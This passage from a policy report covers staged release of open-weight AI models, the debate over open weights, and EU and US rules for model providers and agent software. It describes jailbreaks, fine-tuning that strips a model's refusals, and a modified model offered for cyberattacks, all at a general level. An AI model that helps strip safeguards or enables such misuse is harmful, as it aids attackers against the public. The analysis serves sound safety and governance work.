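| Hosted access for the public | Unexpected uses, new jailbreaks and attempts at misuse | Add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model |
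| Fine-tuning on the developer's service | What people train the model to do, and how its refusals hold up | Inspect or shut down altered versions |
| Weights for vetted researchers | How the model responds to direct changes to its weights | Postpone the public release, although a recipient could leak the file |
| Weights for everyone | Whatever users choose to share | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |

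A developer may deliberately choose not to block harmful training data during fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reason that the purpose is to observe realistic misuse, and that strict rules would only teach people to disguise it.

The stages can be short. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July that Thinking Machines was previewing Inkling-Small and would publish its weights after testing. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as July 30, about two weeks later. Two weeks is enough time to find common failures, but probably not enough to study how a model behaves after many kinds of retraining. Thinking Machines argues that stages have to move quickly because defenders learn little of use from a model that newer ones have already overtaken.

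Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more carefully because it could be misused. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. By early October, someone was nevertheless offering a modified version on Hugging Face for use in cyberattacks. A staged release can help developers learn what a model can do, but it doesn't make the model's refusals harder to remove. Someone who plans to misuse a model also has good reason to avoid the monitored stages and wait for the weights.

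Some proposals fall between releasing a model fully and withholding it. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. All three have practical problems. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Approved hardware is specialised, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

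### The case for and against open release

Thinking Machines defends open weights mainly as a way to spread power. It argues that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern AI. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, let researchers do safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and let owners keep sensitive data on their own premises.

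In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concludes that the safeguards of every open-weight model can probably be removed, so a bad release decision could be catastrophic and irreversible. Hadley calls for testing before release how well a model's refusals resist removal, and for obligations on companies that run open models for customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, since clear evidence of harm could arrive too late to act on.

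Supporters of release often answer by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They argue that if a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on this argument, and DeepSeek has built it into its policy. A DeepSeek model that is weaker in a given risk area than the strongest open model qualifies for release after the usual safety assessment. One that matches or beats the strongest open model needs extra analysis and a committee's approval. One that matches the best closed models also needs a documented safety margin.

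Small additions to risk accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If each of ten releases raised the risk of some attack by 5%, an invented figure, together they would raise it by 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. DeepSeek's lowest tier could contribute to this, because the standard for comparison rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. OpenAI drew the same lesson from its own study and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

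Open models can also help defenders. A hospital's security staff, for example, can run one on their own systems to find flaws without waiting for a provider to grant access. Thinking Machines admits that it doesn't know whether this outweighs the help to attackers, who could exploit many unpatched systems at once. Attackers may well benefit first, because owners of self-hosted agents are slow to install fixes.

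Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest models to remain mostly limited to well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power. This is only partly reassuring, since they acknowledge that one such group can remove a model's safety controls and share the result with everyone.

Different arguments for openness apply to different models. A clinic that wants private summaries can use a modest model, and Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to publish the most dangerous models. The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer, because withholding only the most capable models leaves a few companies in control of them. Anyone who accepts that argument still has good reason to demand tests of retrained copies before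 release, since an attacker would use a retrained copy.

### Who has to maintain what

After a model is released, upkeep falls to several people who may not know of one another. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone modifies an open model. European law settles part of this question.

| Part | Who can repair it | Main duty under EU law |
|---|---|---|
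| Original model | Its developer, by publishing a new version | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data; much more for the most powerful models |
| Fine-tuned or converted copy | Whoever made it, by repeating the work | Usually none under the rules for models |
| Agent software | The project's maintainers, or the publisher of a fork | Depends on whether someone supplies it commercially |
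| Settings on one machine | The owner or administrator | No general duty to keep safety controls on |

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Article 53 normally requires them to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

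The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Act lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. With open weights, this could stop new downloads from the provider but wouldn't remove the copies already on people's machines.

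Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor hours on similar hardware. The clinic's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of this, but so would retraining the model to answer every harmful request. The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to how a modification affects the model's refusals.

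A separate rule covers finished AI systems. The clinic could become the provider of a high-risk system if it turned its summariser into a tool for triaging emergency patients, even without any fine-tuning. The duties for that kind of system begin in December 2027.

Agent software falls under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847). Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers must normally provide security fixes for at least five years and ship products with secure default settings. Security updates must also install automatically where feasible, unless the user opts out. A company that sold OpenClaw with its current defaults and short support periods might struggle to comply.

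The Act places fewer duties on open-source projects, and none on people who publish code outside commercial activity. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but they don't face fines. A company that sells an agent built on a fork of OpenClaw counts as a manufacturer, so it must check the code it borrowed and tell the original maintainers about any flaws it finds there.

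The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. The news site Transformer reported that month that members of Congress had proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none had passed. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Its law targets companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and doesn't require owners of self-hosted agents to install patches.
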